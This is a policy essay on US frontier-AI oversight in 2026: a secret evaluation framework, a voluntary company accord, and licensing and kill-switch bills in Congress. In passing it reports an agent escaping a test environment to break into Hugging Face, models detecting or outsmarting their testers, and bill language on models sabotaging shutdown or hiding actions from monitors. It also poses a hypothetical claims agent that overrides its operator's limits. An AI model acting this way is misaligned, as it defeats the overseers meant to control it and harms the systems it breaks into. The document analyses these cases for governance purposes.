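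The decisions would reportedly go through Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the administration had launched that week. Executive Order 14409 had called for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. That part of the order includes nothing about choosing who may use a model. If CNBC's source is right, officials gave the clearinghouse a second job with much more power. The claim rests on one anonymous person, so it needs more corroboration than the account of the GPT-5.6 preview, whose main points OpenAI confirmed.

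Government selection can also change which countries benefit. When the Commerce Department partly restored access to Mythos 5 on June 26, it did so only for selected large American companies and agencies, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). OpenAI's planned second group for GPT-5.6 was to include some international partners, so officials were not always excluding foreigners. But a company choosing its own partners mostly considers security and sales, while officials also consider foreign policy. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) concluded that allies would have to get used to being trusted partners only some of the time.

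### The unpublished framework

The framework was due by August 1. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft and sent edits in late July. On August 3, the administration announced that it had met the deadline, according to Fortune (2026), but it didn't disclose what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. The next day, officials went over the document in Washington with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller firms. Forlini (2026) wrote in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that they were reviewing a current draft and that it was unclear whether the framework was final.

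The White House said it had no plans to publish its AI framework, but a few details have become public. Companies can submit closed models for government review under agreed security terms, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models once a developer has released them.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country can't have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Classifying the hacking tests makes sense, but it is harder to see why the procedure has to be secret. The administration may have had a good reason, but it didn't give one. The executive order had already outlined the procedure publicly, and foreign spies would learn little from knowing which office handles applications or how many days it has to reply.

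Five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, wrote to the administration on August 3 asking for details of what they called its "unpredictable approach". More than two months later, the framework was still unpublished. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed things outsiders still didn't know, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

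Because of the secrecy, companies that only rent a model cannot find out whether the next GPT or Claude is under review or when they might get it. The law firm Spencer Fane describes the result as structural uncertainty with no end date. Large developers can at least contact the officials involved.

### Is it licensing in all but name?

Timothy Lee made the claim early, in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026), published on June 29. He wrote that the big question after Anthropic's shutdown was whether the government had singled out one company, and that the request to OpenAI showed that it had not. Adam Conner, who also wrote the October list of open questions, gives the fullest version of the argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a progressive advocacy group. He argues that no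 single step amounts to licensing, but that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it.

An ordinary licensing law bars companies from selling something without permission, lets an authority refuse permission, and penalizes companies that sell anyway. The executive order does none of these things. Conner's case therefore depends on what would happen to a developer that refused the review.

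A developer that refused would risk an export-control letter like the one Anthropic received. Conner calls this an implicit threat to every future frontier model, and Spencer Fane says the criminal penalties behind the letter made the voluntary scheme coercive in practice. The Commerce Department can send such a letter without warning, and did so two weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview began. Developers have other reasons to stay on good terms with the federal government. In May, before there was an order to comply with, Axios reported that AI companies saw the need to work with the government to avoid "more draconian steps".

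There is also evidence that the threat was weaker than Conner suggests. According to Digital Today, The Information reported on June 13 that the White House had no plan to extend the export controls to other AI companies. OpenAI was also already working with the administration on GPT-5.6 before Anthropic's shutdown, so fear of a similar letter can't explain all of its cooperation. Nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had released the model to everyone on June 26.

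The government's legal basis for compelling a developer is weak. The executive order cites only "the Constitution and the laws of the United States", not a specific statute. That is enough for a president to have federal agencies test models that companies offer, but the government would normally need a law passed by Congress to forbid a release. So far it has used export law, which many lawyers doubt covers a model that stays on its developer's servers.

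The order's promise not to require licences covers only what Section 3 authorises, and a later section leaves agencies' existing legal powers untouched. The Commerce Department could therefore use export law against Anthropic ten days later without breaking the order. Conner calls that action a stark contradiction of the promise, but on the text alone, I think this goes a little too far. The clause protects developers much less than it seems to, because it doesn't stop the government from restricting a model in other ways.

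An informal system can also be harder to challenge than a formal one. A company that is refused a licence can usually contest the decision, while one that has agreed to a request has nothing to take to court. Conner imagines an administration secretly giving a new model to one political party before an election and withholding it from the other. He offers no evidence that this has happened, and his organisation is a political opponent of the president, but his worry would apply to any president who could choose early users in secret. He says the government may need to restrict a dangerous model, but asks Congress to make such restrictions temporary and subject to public disclosure and court review.

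The opposite criticism is that the government can't make an unwilling developer take part. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that the review would gather sensitive details about the most capable models in federal computer systems, making those systems an attractive target for hackers.

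The clearest gap in the framework is foreign developers. A source told Axios that it depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that". On July 17 the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which CNBC said had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. David Sacks, who had defended the action against Anthropic a month earlier, wrote that America would lose the race "if we bog ourselves down".

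Both criticisms can be right, because they apply to different developers. For a large American company with a model near the level of Mythos, "licensing" fairly described the process in late June and early July, even though no law required approval. A developer that is abroad, or that cares little about what the US government thinks, can ignore the process. This distributes the burden awkwardly, since informal pressure works best on companies that were already willing to talk.

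### The September accord

The administration's next step relied more on the companies to check themselves. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments, which Trump called corporate "self-policing". Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and bring in outside auditors. A board committee at each company is to review whether it is keeping these promises.

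The accord covers some dangers that the June test leaves out, including biological and chemical threats and models that break into computer systems without being told to. Its monitoring also starts during training, well before the 30-day window. But officials have a smaller role under the accord, because it relies on auditors hired by the companies. Under the June order, the government's own experts examine the model.

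Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The group is to report on AI's opportunities and risks within 120 days, or by around the start of February 2027. At its first meeting, in mid-October, it asked the president's science advisers to look into cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Clayton said the group had also set out a path for ensuring the companies carried out the accord. It is unclear how it could do this if one of them stopped cooperating. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* had noted in early October that the accord seemed to have no legal force and that nothing published gave the group a role in enforcing it.

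The companies did accept some dates at a later meeting with officials. By December 31, each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for monitoring its models, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the same day. The published milestones don't require a company to delay a model if its auditor finds a problem.

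## Bills in Congress that would require approval before release

Several members of Congress want a law that would give officials the power to refuse a release, which neither the June executive order nor the September accord does. Senator Adam Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler have introduced the American AI Security Act. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have published the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft for comment but have not introduced it. A fourth measure, a Democratic bill to create an AI Safety Board, would have provided for 45 days' access to a model, but opponents blocked it in the Senate in September.

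The measures differ most in who tests a model and in what happens if the testing isn't finished on time.

### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a comparison for the newsletter Transformer, describes it as a full licensing regime for advanced models. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would have to approve a model before its developer could release it. Independent verification organisations would test models instead of government staff.

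Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, but developers could no longer refuse the government's request and risk the consequences. Under licensing, a developer also normally can't release a model until the regulator approves it, however long that takes.

Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard. The SAFE AI Act would give that job to government evaluators, who would test a model before the company used it internally and again before release. The model would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Evaluators working inside the company could start testing before a model was finished and would still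 be there when the developer changed it, so a fixed review period would matter less than it does for outside evaluators.

The draft also covers earlier stages of development than the other measures. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight" of development, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. A rule that covers only release can't prevent such research, because a company could use an unreleased model to build the next one.

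The penalties are civil, according to a press release from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. An earlier House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, had penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). That maximum comes to $365 million over a year, roughly what a leading model costs to develop. A large developer might pay it if the only alternative were losing a year of sales.

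Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the bills they compare, but they object to its timetable. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months. If the president signed the bill in March 2027, most of it would not apply until September 2028. The government would need some of that time to hire evaluators and write standards, but developers would release several more generations of models in the meantime.

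### One model's path through the American AI Security Act

The American AI Security Act is narrower. Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on November 10. According to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, the Commerce Department would write the regulations for "covered foundation models" with the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other officials.

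If the regulations were in force, a developer with a finished covered model might give the NSA access to it on March 1, along with information about how it trained the model, what safety tests it ran and how it plans to release it. The NSA would then have 30 days to determine whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. If the reviewers needed more time, they could extend the review by another 30 days, to April 30.

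If the NSA finds nothing worrying, the developer can release the model. If it makes recommendations, the developer generally has to implement them before release. Strengthening a filter against requests for malicious code, for example, could easily take longer than the review. The 60-day limit therefore applies only to the government's review, and the public may have to wait longer.

If the NSA hasn't finished its review by April 30, the developer may release the model anyway. This stops officials from blocking a model by never deciding, and gives them a strong reason to staff the review properly. But a dangerous model could reach the public because the reviewers were busy. A developer might also benefit from giving slow or confusing answers to the NSA's questions, so the regulations would need to specify when a submission is complete and whether the review period pauses while reviewers wait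 for a reply.

The developer would have to go through the review again before deploying the model with "substantial modifications". If every update counted as substantial, the NSA would be reviewing the same few models repeatedly, because developers update them often. But if almost none did, a developer could get a weak version approved and then improve it without another review.

An agent builder that only writes prompts and connects tools doesn't change the base model, so it would probably have nothing to submit. The requirement is less clear for a builder that fine-tunes the model, because extra training can weaken a model's safeguards or make it better at a dangerous task. The regulations would have to specify whether fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification and, if so, whether the builder or the original developer must submit the model to the NSA.

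MeriTalk's account mentions no penalties for a developer that skips the review. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees.

### A charter for the whole company

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, proposes licensing AI companies as well as models. She released her National AI Charter Act as a framework on October 1 and has not yet turned it into a bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress itself would have to authorise any AI company valued at $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would charter smaller ones. Charters would need renewal every ten years. Companies would also have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government testing facilities and get federal approval before releasing them.

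The framework doesn't define "AI company". Taken literally, it could apply to Avallon, the seven-person start-up whose agents process insurance claims using rented models. Avallon would then need a federal charter, an independent chief safety officer and board seats for a union representative and a public-interest advocate. Jayapal may well not intend this, but an agent builder would want the definition settled first.

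### What the bills need in order to pass

The two introduced bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, which would be friendlier to them. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 in November, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres strongly influenced their choice.

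President Trump prefers voluntary commitments and could veto a licensing bill. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. If everyone voted and every Democrat voted in favour, the sponsors would still need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Support for testing isn't confined to one party, since two sponsors, Maloy and Lawler, are Republicans. But Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast about AI risk, says the votes "aren't quite there yet" (Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*).

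### The case for a licence

A developer knows more about its model than anyone else and has the most to gain from releasing it. If it can release the model first and answer questions about safety later, other people have to discover the dangers, often by being harmed. Requiring a licence makes the developer present its safety evidence before release, when it is still easy to hold the model back.

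Schiff's main argument is that competition undermines voluntary rules. He told a technology summit in October that there was "too much profit motive, too much of a collective action problem" for them to work (MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*). A company that delays a model to make it safer gives its rivals time to catch up. Anthropic, for example, postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called that delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Requiring every developer to wait for approval would remove this disadvantage for careful companies.

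A 60-day review would delay a model's release, but the developer could spend that time training its next model, unless a law also limited development, as SAFE might. Chinese developers would not have to wait for a review. Amodei puts the American lead over them at rarely more than six to twelve months, so a 60-day delay looks long by comparison.

Supporters also point out that other dangerous industries already work this way. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed Jayapal's framework, according to Broadband Breakfast. She compared AI companies with banks, pharmaceutical firms and nuclear operators, which must all accept public conditions before they can open, and said AI companies "should be no different". An aircraft manufacturer likewise has to show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that a new design meets safety standards, and needs further approval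 for major changes to the design.

Gottheimer and Lawler's American AI Security Act has a 60-day maximum for review and an automatic release, as American drug law did until 1962. Under that law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. When the maker of thalidomide applied in 1960, an FDA reviewer named Frances Kelsey repeatedly sent the application back as incomplete, and each time the 60 days started again. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries, but it never went on general sale in America. Congress then changed the law so that the FDA must approve a new drug before a company can sell it.

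Agent builders could benefit from a licensing law too. A company that depends on Claude or GPT would rather wait two months for a new model than build on it and then suddenly lose it. Officials could still withdraw a model after approving it, but they would have had a chance to find the problem before customers relied on it.

Requiring approval before release does little to prevent harm from a model that no one has yet tried to release. In July an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, using two models, one of them an unreleased prototype (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would not have applied to that prototype. SAFE covers internal deployment, but this happened during an evaluation, which comes before a deployment decision. A law meant to prevent such incidents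 would have to cover how companies run their tests as well as what they do with the results.

### Who would do the testing

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on an earlier blueprint for testing frontier models, warns that a rule requiring approval before release "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

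Freedom Bunker reports that Google alone released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. If each had needed a full 60-day review, the government would have been reviewing all four at once, along with any models other developers had submitted. If there were too few reviewers, models would be delayed under the MONITOR Act but could be released without a finished review under the American AI Security Act.

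Each bill tries to solve this differently. The MONITOR Act would bring in outside verifiers, who might be able to hire faster and pay more than the government can. Gottheimer says outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews (MeriTalk). The clearances are important for the NSA's part of the work because an outside group may not know which hacking techniques foreign intelligence services already use.

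The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are only about five frontier developers. It suggests that with so few, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch. CAISI has also shown that it can work quickly when officials consider a model important, since it tested GPT-5.6 within OpenAI's 13-day preview. But the White House chose when to step in in that case, while a law would require the same effort for every covered model. A sponsor who wants an effective approval requirement would therefore have to secure funding for the testing as well as the legal authority.

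### Would licensing protect the largest developers?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, objects to Amodei's proposals for federal law on the grounds of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. He argues that rules designed for developers that can afford "armies of lawyers" let established companies write the rules and then shut everyone else out. He also complains that Amodei spends pages on controlling AI but doesn't discuss how to control the officials who could switch it off.

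Large developers have asked for rules like these. OpenAI advocated licensing frontier models around the time of the first international AI safety summit in 2023, according to the think tank CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Amodei's outline of November 30 includes independent testing and would let the government block models that fail (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026)). Their support is weaker evidence than Le Pogam suggests. A company can favour a rule because it will hurt smaller rivals, because it is worried about the danger, or both, and the rule would work the same way whatever the motive.

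If a licensing law covered only base models, a smaller company that builds agents on a rented model wouldn't need a licence, though it would have to wait for the model to be approved and might pay more to use it. A smaller company that wanted to train a rival to GPT or Claude would bear the full cost of the review. That cost would probably be small compared with what a serious entrant already spends on training. The delay could hurt more, because a new company may have no older product earning money while it waits.

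Capture can also weaken the testing itself. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and 346 people died when two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019. Schiff's verifiers, unlike Boeing's staff, are supposed to be independent of the developers, but they could still go easy on a developer if it could choose and pay them. Much of that temptation would go away if the regulator assigned the verifiers and paid them from a fee charged to every developer. SAFE's government evaluators wouldn't be paid by developers, but they would work among a developer's staff and might hope to get a job there later.

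### Can anyone show that a general-purpose model is safe?

A drug company tests a particular dose on patients with a particular disease, but a frontier model has no comparable list of uses. Customers will ask it for things that no tester thought of, and agent builders will connect it to tools that didn't exist during testing. A test can show that a model can break into a network, but a failed attempt may only mean that the tester used the wrong prompt or gave the model too little time.

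Models are also becoming harder to examine. Nat Purser, of a research institute that wants audits for all frontier developers, told AP that it is "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank wary of government power over AI, acknowledges that some models have already outsmarted the people testing them. If a model can detect when it is being tested, its good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

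A licensing law doesn't have to require proof of safety. The FDA doesn't require it for drugs. It weighs a drug's benefits against its known risks, approves it for certain uses, and keeps collecting reports of side effects once people are taking it. A model regulator could similarly approve a model with conditions, such as a particular set of filters or limited access to its most dangerous abilities.

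The American AI Security Act covers only a few dangers, which makes testing easier. Testers can't determine whether a model is safe in general, but they can try to find out whether it gives a novice more help with a chemical weapon than the models already on sale. The narrow list omits other risks, such as a model that acts against its developer's instructions without being unusually good at hacking or weapons science. The bill also makes release depend on the NSA's recommendations, which gives the agency wide discretion unless the regulations explain what it may recommend and on what grounds.

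The SAFE AI Act could cover more of these dangers, since the government would write the standards and could update them. It would also face the testing problem more often. Regulators can easily check whether a developer has kept certain records or run certain tests, but a standard requiring a model to remain under human control may be impossible to check with current methods. A regulator that took such a standard literally might approve nothing, and one under pressure to approve something might accept a reassuring test result that shows very little about whether the model will stay under control.

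### Free speech and prior restraint

The Cato Institute argues that the First Amendment protects much of the expression involved in developing and using AI. It fears that an administration could punish a company whose model it considers "too woke" by calling the model dangerous. Most of its complaint is about the informal powers the administration already uses. It cites Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, as saying that the government would likely use export controls again on a company that doesn't "cooperate".

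A licensing law could list the dangers officials may consider, require them to explain a refusal and let the developer appeal. In those respects, a carefully written version of the MONITOR Act would give developers more protection than they have now.

A law that requires permission before release resembles a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's system for licensing films. It held that a censor must decide quickly and prove that the film is not protected by the First Amendment, and that a court must be able to review the decision promptly.

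Courts have come close to applying the same reasoning to software. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, partly because it gave officials too much discretion. The full court then agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the courts never issued a final ruling on the question.

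A hosted frontier model is further from ordinary speech than Bernstein's code was, because its customers never see the weights. A reviewer testing whether it can break into a power company's network is also judging the model's abilities, not the opinions it expresses. But a model's answers are mostly words, even when they explain how to make a nerve agent. A court would probably view a law aimed at a few dangerous abilities more favorably than one that let officials refuse any model they considered unsafe.

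The burden of proof could be the biggest legal problem for licensing. The strongest argument for licensing is that developers should have to show that their models are safe, but *Freedman* requires the government to justify restraining speech. If courts treated releasing a model as speech, the MONITOR Act would be harder to defend than the American AI Security Act, under which the government can no longer block a model if it misses a short deadline. That automatic release makes Gottheimer and Lawler's bill weaker as a safety measure but would probably help it survive in court.

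## Bills that would let officials or courts stop a dangerous model

Other proposals in Congress would let developers release a model without approval, but let the government stop it if it turned out to be dangerous. The government would have to show that the model is dangerous, and customers could use it in the meantime. A licensing law would instead make customers wait while the developer shows that its model is acceptable.

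Two bills of this kind, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), reached the House on July 23. Anthropic has shown lawmakers its own draft, and three senators were negotiating another bill until their talks stalled in September. All four proposals address extreme dangers but define them so differently that officials could stop a model under one but not another.

### How dangerous is dangerous enough?

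The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

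- giving help that isn't publicly available to someone developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so the risk must exist now, but the harm could be months away. The bill doesn't say how likely the harm must be.

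Anthropic's draft uses the same numbers. According to Reuters, which cites a Politico report from October, the government could block a model's release or use only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent and threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a cyberattack, the creation or release of a biological weapon, or the model evading its developer's controls. A model that could help someone make a nerve agent, which is a chemical weapon, seems to fall outside this list, however many people the agent might kill. Only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, according to the law firm Baker Botts in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

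The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security stop a model after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. One kind is conduct that a developer or operator didn't intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The other kinds don't require any damage. They include a model sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut it down, concealing its actions from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. Incidents during structured testing don't count.

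The sponsors, Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, say the bill addresses the problems behind OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and the June order against Anthropic, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office. As written, the bill might not have applied to either case. Nobody has publicly shown that Fable caused an incident of the kind the bill lists. Broadband Breakfast points out in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) that the Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. A lawyer could argue that the bill's exception for testing ends once a model escapes, because the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment. But the exception also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

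The FRONTIER Act covers unreleased models more clearly, since an emergency order can restrict a model's development or internal use. After the Hugging Face breach, co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam nonetheless wanted to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

The Senate draft is the hardest to assess because the negotiators never published a text. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had not agreed on how much power the government should have. Everett and Gold (2026),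 in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, report that the talks were at a standstill by September 29 and that Cruz said his committee couldn't take up a bill until after the election.

### The November changes to the FRONTIER Act

In September, Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's lead sponsor, hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Instead, his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, began rewriting the bill.

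The July version would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in areas such as safety audits and incident reporting. Trahan's outline of November 19 would override weaker state laws but keep stricter ones. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

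Neither account mentions a change to the emergency orders. Trahan had not published new bill text by November 26, so the July wording remains the best guide to how they would work.

### A model that helps break into hospitals

Suppose a developer releases a model in April. In May, investigators discover that a criminal gang has used it to break into four hospitals through a flaw in their scheduling software. The attacks cost the hospitals $20 million, but nobody was hurt. Another 300 hospitals use the same software, and the model can write a working attack on it within minutes.

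Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would take this evidence to a judge. A cyberattack is one of the listed causes, so the argument would mostly be about scale. At $5 million per hospital, the gang would have to attack more than 200 hospitals to cause over $1 billion in damage. The department might do better to argue that more than 50 patients could die or be seriously injured if many hospitals had to turn ambulances away at once. The developer could reply that it has closed the gang's accounts, or that the software company is about to fix the flaw. Until the judge ruled, the model would stay online for other customers.

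Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could stop a model the same day with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step by explaining in writing why there was no time. The developer would then have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days after that request to decide. The government would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order, but the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary had chosen, would judge that evidence.

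A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To keep the model offline longer, the Secretary must issue a final order with written reasons. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after a new finding. The developer might argue that 300 separate break-ins over a summer are not "a single incident", a phrase that the bill doesn't define.

Under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security probably couldn't order anything in May. Nobody has died, and the damage is well below $100 million. The model also followed the gang's instructions, so it hasn't obviously pursued a goal of its own. At the same cost per hospital, the gang could attack another 15 hospitals before the department could act, unless people died first.

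The result is different if no criminals are involved. Suppose an insurer tells its claims agent to stay out of patients' records, but the agent breaks into a hospital's network to finish a claim. Homeland Security could act immediately, even if nobody was harmed, because the Kill Switch Act treats disobeying an operator in a context involving critical infrastructure as a loss of control. Under the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft, the government would have to show that the agent's behaviour could lead to a catastrophe. The Kill Switch Act therefore lets the government act faster against a disobedient model than against an obedient one that criminals are using.

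A developer could ask Homeland Security to reconsider within 48 hours of an order. The department would have five days to answer, and failure to answer would count as a refusal. The request would not pause the order. The developer could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying the order could cost up to $20 million a day. The FRONTIER Act's maximum civil penalty is $10 million per violation per day, but wilful violators could also go to prison for up to 10 years.

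Either kind of order could cut off other customers' access to the model overnight. The Kill Switch Act would make the developer notify these customers, as far as practicable, and tell them how the order might affect them. The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so a business might wait weeks for an official explanation. A FRONTIER order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model unless the order exempted them, so an agent builder couldn't just switch to its own customised copy.

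### Would a high threshold come too late?

An obvious weakness of the Kill Switch Act's damage test is that somebody has to suffer damage before the test is met. The government handles many faulty products this way, leaving them on sale until people report injuries, but this works less well if the first serious incident could be enormous. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft avoid this problem by basing their tests on what a model could do.

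These bills require the government to predict an extreme event. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed by the leading developers has caused over $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. A model could still meet the legal threshold, but officials would have no earlier disaster to compare it with. They would need to explain how an ability seen in testing could lead to mass casualties, and the developer's own experts could dispute that explanation.

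On the public evidence, Fable would probably have passed this test in June. The jailbreak that Amazon reported fell far short of showing that more than 50 people were in danger. Supporters of a high threshold would call that the right outcome. But if officials had stronger classified evidence, they would have needed a way to show it to a judge.

A much lower threshold would be easy to misuse. Almost any capable model could help someone commit a $1 million fraud, so a test set at that level would let officials stop whichever model they liked. Police can already pursue people who commit smaller crimes, and developers can close their accounts. The FRONTIER Act's threshold leaves a bigger gap for harm that builds up gradually. If thousands of people each used a model for a different fraud, the total could pass $1 billion without any single incident coming close to the threshold.

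### Should a judge decide first?

The June order is a good argument for going to a judge first, because a judge would have asked the Commerce Department what the danger was before customers lost the model.

The hospitals in the hypothetical might disagree, since the gang could open new accounts while the lawyers argued. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours in an emergency, so the delay could be short if Anthropic's draft allows such orders. But a judge isn't an expert on attack code and might defer to the department when it said that lives were at risk.

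The FRONTIER Act lets officials act first but delays court review for too long. Except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. The June shutdown lasted 18 days, so under this bill a similar order could begin and end without any judge examining the evidence. A court reviewing a final order would ask whether the decision was arbitrary or unlawful, which is an easier standard for the government to meet than proving that the model is dangerous.

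The bill does fix several problems with the June order. The Secretary would have to tell the developer what would end the restriction, respond within 14 days to a request to lift it, and send Congress a copy of the order within three days. A better arrangement might let officials stop a model immediately but make the order expire after a few days unless a judge extended it. That would protect the hospitals over a weekend and give the developer a hearing soon afterwards.

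The FRONTIER Act would also make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This might not prevent another order like the one in June, because a future Secretary could cite the risk of foreign military intelligence using a model, as Lutnick did, and argue that the bill didn't apply. Anthropic's draft reportedly goes further and bars every other department, agency and officer from suspending a model. That would protect developers from conflicting demands from several agencies, but it would leave nobody else to act if the Commerce Department were slow.

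### A bill drafted by a company it would regulate

Anthropic has an interest in how these powers work. A government order shut down two of its models in June, and another sudden shutdown would be especially costly while it prepares to sell shares to the public. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the draft reflects policy proposals the company had already published and would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments".

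The draft would also create work for Anthropic. The proposals behind it would apply only to developers that build very large models and either have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to test their models, report serious incidents and accept regular outside evaluations. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The developer could pay the evaluator, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

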